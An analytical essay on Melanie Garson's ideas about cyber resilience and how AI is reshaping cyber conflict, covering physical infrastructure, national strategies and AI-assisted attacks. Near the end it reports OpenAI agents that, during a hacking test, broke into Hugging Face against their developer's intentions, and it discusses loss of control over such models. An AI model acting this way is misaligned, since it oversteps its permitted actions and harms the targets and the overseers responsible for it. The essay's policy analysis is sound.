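Soldiers talk about a "kill chain", the series of steps from finding a target to destroying it. If a defender breaks one link, the attack fails. Garson suggested on the ITSPmagazine podcast thinking of a "kill web" instead, because modern systems are so interconnected that damage can travel by many routes.

In one of her examples, a country's own security measure disrupted its farms. Israel jams GPS signals as part of its defences, and phones there may show their owners to be in Beirut. Farms near the northern border had tractors and crop-spraying machines that relied on GPS, and younger workers didn't know how to operate them without it, so the farms had to call in older drivers. Somebody looking only for enemy hackers would probably have missed this risk.

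The kill web is a metaphor, though, and Garson offers no method for drawing one. In her keynote *Seismic Shifts, Solar Storms & Sapphire Screens*, she called for better ways to visualise how such risks combine, which suggests she doesn't think anyone has a good method yet.

She advises security companies to "look down the stack". She accepts that email fraud is a huge problem and a huge market, but she thinks the industry pays too little attention to the underlying cables, satellites and receiving stations. She was impressed by a start-up that secures data within the optical fibre itself, which might let a country safely use a cable from a supplier it distrusts, such as China's Huawei. This would stop the supplier from reading the data, but it wouldn't prevent an anchor from cutting the cable.

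The advice addresses a real neglect but would have done little for Costa Rica, where Conti attacked government computer systems, not cables. CrowdStrike's fault was also in software. A government that spent its whole budget on cables and other physical infrastructure would still be vulnerable to ransomware and faulty updates.

### What she wants governments to do

In Schenker's *Interview Of The Week, Melanie Garson, Cyber Resilience Expert*, Garson compares a broken lift, which traps people until they are rescued, with a broken escalator, which they can still walk up. She wants governments to find the places where one failure would stop everything, and then to "design escalators". Most of the detailed recommendations come from the institute's 2022 commentary, and the advice on satellites is Garson's own.

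The institute wants states to organise cyber defence nationally instead of leaving each firm to protect itself. It quotes Ian Levy, former technical director of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), who asked whether a ten-person software company could reasonably be expected to defend itself from the Russians. Organising cyber defence nationally is the easiest recommendation to judge because governments have already tried it. The World Bank counts 136 countries with a national cybersecurity strategy in 2024, up from 76 in 2018. Ghana set up a national authority and strengthened its incident response team, and now ranks third in Africa on a global index.

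NCSI's *Costa Rica* sets out the country's strategy for 2023 to 2027, which a national directorate is meant to run. The United States announced $25 million for a security operations centre there, according to the World Economic Forum's *Cybersecurity lessons from Latin America's battle against ransomware threats* (2024). That is less than the estimated cost of one day of the 2022 attacks. The World Bank admits that whether a strategy works depends on leadership, steady funding and implementation. The institute's slogan, a move from a "3G approach" to a "6G approach", would not help a minister decide what to buy.

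The institute also recommends protecting education and the media alongside health and energy. It reports that attacks on education rose by 44 per cent in a year, and says a country's future depends partly on research. The case for the media is also strong, because a government has to reach people in an emergency, and Russia's destruction of Ukrainian radio towers showed how an enemy can prevent that. A parliament could put this recommendation into law fairly easily, but the institute doesn't estimate its cost. Most schools have far less to spend on security than a power company does, so calling them critical will change little unless the state pays.

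Training has to reach everyone "from policymakers to penetration testers" (people authorised to break into systems to find their flaws). Americas Quarterly reports a complaint that Costa Rica's emergency decree, for example, handed control to officials with no training in cybersecurity. In Britain, the MP Neil Shastri-Hurst, writing in UK Defence Journal, suggests more secondments between government and industry, which he expects to be fairly cheap. Secondments would help less in a country where both government and industry are short of specialists.

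Back-up from large technology companies could cost much more. Ukraine received much of its help free, but another chapter in the CSIS collection puts Microsoft's spending at over $400 million and the reported cost of running Starlink there at $20 million a month. A country facing a ransomware gang can't assume that anyone will help it for free, so it would need a contract before the crisis. When a cable breaks, the cable that takes over its traffic increasingly belongs to a company such as Google, which has invested in about 26 cables. Garson questions how comfortable countries are with "outsourcing their baseline resilience to private companies".

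The 2022 commentary simply recommends "harnessing the relationship with big tech". After Garson had left the Tony Blair Institute, Keegan McBride wrote a more detailed plan, the paper behind the institute's *Governments Must Have "Digital Back-Ups" to Keep Services Running During Future Crises* (2026). McBride proposes "digital embassies", copies of essential state systems that a government keeps or runs in a friendly country. Governments would decide beforehand which services must survive and when the copies would take over. They would also keep control of encryption and identity systems, avoid relying on a single provider, and rehearse the switch with their allies.

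Diplomacy is the vaguest item on the list. The institute wants countries to have a say in international standards, and Garson complained in 2024 that the UN's forthcoming Global Digital Compact barely mentioned infrastructure resilience. The delay in the Red Sea suggests that diplomats could be more useful by agreeing on permits and safe access for repair ships before a cable breaks. This would cost little, and companies can't do it alone.

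Garson's last recommendation concerns satellites and their ground stations. Governments treat satellites as a backup for broken cables, but in 2024 Starlink owned 6,206 of the 8,300 in operation. That May, a geomagnetic storm forced more than 5,000 satellites to change position and slowed Starlink's service. Launching more satellites adds backup but crowds the orbits, and one collision could set off others. Regulators and satellite operators would have to manage that risk together, probably across many countries.

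Securing ground stations is more manageable. The hackers who attacked Viasat got in through its management network on the ground, so Garson is right that protecting the satellite alone isn't enough. Her cheapest suggestion is a shortwave radio in every house.

### Britain, and the case for hitting back

Recent British evidence supports the call for national action. The NCSC dealt with 204 "nationally significant" incidents in the year to August 2025, up from 89 the year before, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK*. Shastri-Hurst cites an estimate that one incident, at the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover, cost the economy nearly £2 billion. Chatham House's *The UK must prioritize cybersecurity or be left dangerously exposed* (2025) calls for decisive action on resilience, and MacColl and Jarnecki (2026), in *Rebooting the UK's cyber strategy*, want the government to intervene more. Richard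 Horne, who runs the NCSC, said in November 2026, "For decades we have collectively got away with tech on the cheap" (Constantin, 2026, *NCSC annual review*). The agency is now asking for urgent investment, partly because it expects AI-powered attacks on infrastructure within two years.

Another of Horne's figures fits Garson's argument less well. In a lecture covered by RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, he said the NCSC had managed more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and its suppliers in the year to May 2026, and believed about three-quarters were linked to states. If so, Britain might do better to concentrate on a few hostile governments than to prepare for everything. But Horne counted only cyber incidents, so his figures leave out storms and dragged anchors, however much damage they do.

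Some British experts think resilience is not enough. Lord Sedwill, the former head of the civil service, wants "an offensive element to deterrence". Monica Kello and Richard Harknett go further in RUSI's *Towards a British Approach to Cyber Campaigning*. They argue that complex systems will always have new flaws and that hostile hackers will keep looking for them whatever Britain threatens. They therefore want Britain to disrupt those hackers continuously while it repairs its own networks. Their example is Operation Cronos, in which the National Crime Agency disrupted the systems of the ransomware gang LockBit, exposed its leader and turned its criminal partners against it. LockBit never properly recovered.

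LockBit is a good example, and Conti's collapse also suggests that ransomware gangs are vulnerable to internal distrust. But offensive operations can't prevent an earthquake or a faulty update, and they compete with resilience for money and attention. An article in War on the Rocks warned that Britain's growing offensive force could make resilience a lower priority. Kello and Harknett reply that a small force can manage if it chooses its targets carefully, although they concede that Britain's National Cyber Force has no publicly acknowledged operations to learn from. Costa Rica, which abolished its army in 1948, would have to rely largely on other countries to go after the gangs.

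## What Garson expects AI to change

Garson gave most of her advice on resilience before AI systems could break into networks with little human help. She does not appear to have published a detailed forecast of how such systems will change cyber conflict. Her views on the subject appear in a few remarks from 2024 and a 2022 Tony Blair Institute paper, and AI is a side issue in most of them.

According to Jio Institute's *Dr. Melanie Garson*, she directs research and insights at ISTARI, a "global cyber collective". The Council on Geostrategy includes AI among the technologies on which she advises governments and companies. Such advice is usually private, so her published remarks may not reflect her current views.

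### Her remarks on AI

Garson's most direct statement about attackers' use of AI came on the ITSPmagazine podcast in June 2024, when she said that AI was accelerating business email compromise, in which a criminal poses as a boss or a supplier to get an employee to send money. She gave no figures and moved straight on to telling security companies to look further down the internet stack. The claim is plausible because a language model can write a fluent message in the victim's language and adapt it to each target, work that used to take criminals time.

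Garson worries more about the technology underneath the new tools. She described technology as a pyramid to which people keep adding layers. In her view, they discuss how to protect the newest layer but pay little attention to the old communications equipment at the bottom, because they assume it will be there. Six weeks later, in her commentary on the CrowdStrike failure, she complained that policymakers were focused on the "very narrow apex of our technology use". Her example was the effort to govern AI's existential risks, the possibility that it could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects.

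The bottom of the pyramid includes electricity. Garson told the podcast that Senegal had bought a supercomputer to join the list of countries that own one, and that it sat unplugged in a basement because the country had no ecosystem to use it. She argued that a government with an unreliable power grid can't improve its access to cloud computing by buying supercomputers. She suggested "compute diplomacy", in which countries would put energy-intensive machines in places with plentiful sustainable electricity, such as Norway. That would ease the power problem, but a country that did its computing in Norway would depend even more on the cables she worries about.

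AI tools also create new dependence. Garson gives the example of Israeli farms that had to call in older drivers when GPS jamming stopped their tractors. She described the tractors as AI-enabled, but the AI itself was neither attacked nor faulty. The geomagnetic storm of May 2024 similarly disrupted farmers who used precision techniques, and some had to stop planting. Garson cites a 2019 study that estimated that losing GPS would cost the United States $1 billion a day.

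A tractor with satellite steering and no AI would also have stopped, so the example is about GPS rather than AI. It supports her point that advanced tools have the weaknesses of the systems they rely on, but it gives little evidence of what AI can do to an opponent.

### More capability, more vulnerability

The Tony Blair Institute's *Software and Hard War* (2022) makes a broader version of this argument. UCL lists Garson as a co-author. The paper's central claim is that "with each escalation in smart and interconnected capability comes increased vulnerability". Although the subtitle mentions "artificially intelligent warfare", most of the paper is about drones and the communications that connect them.

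A drone is more useful to an army if it can share what it sees with commanders and artillery crews. To do that, it needs software, a network and trained operators, and an enemy can attack any of these. Much of the software is open source, so anyone can read and reuse the code. Many drones run on open-source control programs, and the Linux operating system is in almost every device with an embedded computer. Armies get good software cheaply, but a flaw in a popular component affects every product that uses it. The paper reports that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, was looking into whether the way people develop Linux could affect military security, for instance if sanctioned organisations contributed code.

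The paper's main example is Log4j, a free component that programs use to record their own activity. A flaw revealed in December 2021 let an attacker send a program specially written text that, when Log4j recorded it, made the computer fetch and run the attacker's code. Many companies did not know they were using Log4j, because it came inside products they had bought.

The institute says exploitation of the flaw affected 44 per cent of corporate networks worldwide. The number probably comes from the security firm Check Point, which counted networks where someone had tried to use the flaw, so it overstates the number of successful break-ins. The flaw is still a good example of how widely one mistake in shared code can spread.

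The volunteers who maintained Log4j could correct the code in one place, but every company had to find and update its own copies. An AI system that searches code for flaws helps whoever runs it find them much faster. It is much less help to a hospital that has to update hundreds of machines without switching off the ones that patients need.

### How AI helps attackers and defenders

The underlying question is whether a technology helps attackers more than defenders at a given cost and level of skill, which researchers call the offence-defence balance. The slow parts of a serious cyber operation, such as getting into a network and mapping it, are mostly work at a computer, and AI agents can now do much of it. An agent is a program built around an AI model that can break a goal into steps, use other software and change its approach when something fails. CAPSS (2026), a paper from an Indian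 think tank, cites research by the US Congressional Research Service finding that agents reduce the operational burden on sophisticated state attackers. Agents may also let groups with fewer resources attempt more.

Defenders can use the same abilities to find and fix flaws in their own code before anyone else finds them, or to search network records for signs of an intruder. In 2024, Google's Big Sleep, an AI agent that looks for unknown flaws, found one in the widely used open-source database SQLite, and the developers fixed it before it reached an official release. *Minister sets out AI defence plans at Imperial event* (Carrillo, 2026) reports that British government pilots have since found and fixed more than a thousand potential weaknesses.

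In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance and the Character of Cyber Conflict* (2025), Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University examined whether AI will help attackers or defenders more. He collected nine arguments that attackers have the advantage in cyberspace and nine that defenders do, and asked how AI would affect each. He concluded that cyber conflict has too many aspects for a single answer, since AI will strengthen some of the arguments, weaken others and leave some unchanged. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, expressed more concern that new AI capabilities could favour attackers.

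A common forecast in 2026 is that attackers will gain in the short term and defenders in the long term. The long-term case is fairly strong, because a software company can run the best available models on its code as often as it likes before selling it. Attackers would then have to look for whatever those models missed. Until then, attackers can search a vast amount of old code that nobody will rewrite soon.

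How long that period lasts depends partly on who gets the best models first. On 7 April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. *Our updated Cyber Handbook* (Kon and Palmer, 2026) quotes Anthropic's claim that the model can "surpass all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic did not release the model to the public. Forvis Mazars' *Claude Mythos* reports that about a dozen American technology companies, including Microsoft and CrowdStrike, got access through the Project Glasswing programme, and that Anthropic offered it to British banks ten days later.

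Sven Herpig, a security researcher at the European think tank interface, thought this gave defenders the advantage for the time being, but warned in interface's *Claude Mythos' impact on Cybersecurity* that attackers might gain it once the model became public. Restricting access gives defenders more time, but probably not much, because other developers publish "open-weight" models, which anyone can download and run, and which no company can then withdraw. RUSI's *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models* argues that Britain should clarify how its investigatory powers apply to these models before criminal use becomes routine.

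Garson's concern about private companies applies here at least as well as it did to Starlink. Anthropic decided which defenders could find their flaws first, and it began with some of the richest companies in the world, although Costa Rica's social security fund needs the help more than Microsoft does. Her proposal that technology companies publish their rules for intervening in a crisis would be useful here, because a government left off the list would at least know how to get on it.

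### AI in real attacks

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that hackers linked to China had used its Claude model to run an espionage campaign. The hackers targeted about thirty organisations internationally, including chemical manufacturers and government agencies, according to United States Cybersecurity Magazine (2026). Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. Only a few of the intrusions succeeded, and Claude's output sometimes included login details that did not work.

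Criminals use AI for much more than email. Earlier in 2025, Anthropic reported that attackers had used Claude against healthcare organisations and other victims to get into networks and to help set ransom prices and write the demands. RUSI's commentary cites a Google report from May 2026 on criminals who were preparing a mass attack using a previously unknown software flaw. Google was highly confident that they had used AI to develop the exploit.

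These cases go well beyond what Garson described in 2024, but they do not overturn her view of the limits of cyber war. AI makes attacks less laborious but does less to reduce the uncertainty about their effects, which she stressed. That may be why the clearest successes so far are in spying and crime. Spying doesn't require knowing in advance exactly what will break, unlike planning a military assault around a blackout.

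Tests of Mythos Preview suggest that the complexity of an attack is becoming less of an obstacle. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, by the British government's AI Security Institute, found continued improvement on "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which the player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. It also found significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks, which are closer to a real operation. In *Claude Mythos, evaluated*, the AI critic Gary Marcus took some comfort from the institute's description of the systems at risk as "small, weakly defended, and vulnerable", and hoped that no critical infrastructure still fitted it. Costa Rica's experience in 2022 makes that hope hard to count on, and AI companies have released stronger models since April.

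### Attacks that nobody ordered

In Garson's account of cyber conflict, people working for states, criminal gangs, hacktivist groups or companies have goals and decide to attack or defend. This account does not easily fit an event in July 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during a test of the agents' hacking skills. IAPS's *Preparing for Offensive Cyber Agents* calls this the first known case of an AI system choosing a target and carrying out a whole attack against its developer's intentions.

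*Anthropic's AI cyber incidents raise questions*, by Alan Woodward and Rogoyski, gives a reason to be careful about adding agents to the list as a fifth kind of attacker. The two Surrey academics were responding to a statement about separate incidents involving Claude, in which Anthropic wrote of "motivated reasoning" and of a model "willing" to do harm. They think this language of intent could mislead or alarm people. It can also draw attention away from the company that built and ran the system. California, however, has sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

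So the break-in partly fits Garson's category of powerful technology companies, but her remedies for those companies don't apply to it. A published policy on when a company will intervene in a crisis only works if someone at the company makes the decision, and nobody at OpenAI decided to attack Hugging Face. Nor could Hugging Face have deterred the agents with sanctions or turned them against each other, as British police did with LockBit's criminal partners.

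The closest comparison to a runaway agent in Garson's work is CrowdStrike, whose faulty update did enormous damage without hostile intent. Her advice to prepare for failure from any cause covers such an agent better than her account of who fights in cyberspace does. But an agent can try another route when a defender blocks the first, whereas a faulty update does the same thing on every machine and engineers can withdraw it.

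This also weakens her complaint about the "very narrow apex". In 2024 she treated the control of advanced AI as a distraction for governments from the security of networks. Three months before the Hugging Face break-in, *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* (Verma and Tkeshelashvili, 2026) argued that policymakers should treat models like Mythos Preview as a problem of control as well as misuse. The break-in was both a failure to control AI and a network intrusion, so a government that wants secure networks now has to care about how AI companies test their models. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, told developers in October 2026 not to release a system if they could not adequately control its risks. That would not have prevented the July break-in, which happened during a test.

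### Old equipment and new attackers

Garson's stress on infrastructure led her to understate AI's direct offensive power, at least in public. On a podcast in mid-2024, she mentioned AI-assisted fraud as a problem the security industry already had under control commercially, and directed companies' attention to fibre and satellites instead. The Claude espionage campaign became public nearly seventeen months later. Former officials and security experts who spoke to Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity Thought Bubble* (2026) agreed that a major AI-enabled attack was coming, perhaps on utilities or through criminals losing control of their own AI agents. Narayan has called a breach of British cyber defences "likely, if not inevitable".

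Her worry about old equipment has nonetheless become more pressing, for a reason she did not give. She noted on the podcast that power grids contain many devices that are hard to secure. Some of these run for decades, and operators can't easily take them offline for an update. When finding a new flaw took an expert weeks, an obscure controller in a substation was partly protected because few people would bother to study it. AI weakens that protection by making flaws much easier to find. This argument applies much more to the software in power stations and satellite ground stations than to the cables themselves, because a ship can damage a cable with its anchor without anyone finding a software flaw.

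IAPS wants the US government to fund pilots in which AI systems test the defences of hospitals and public utilities that can't afford enough human testers. The pilots would apply AI to the neglected equipment Garson cares about. They would also find many flaws, and a small water company that learns of several hundred in its pumps would still need engineers to fix them and money to replace pumps the manufacturer no longer updates.
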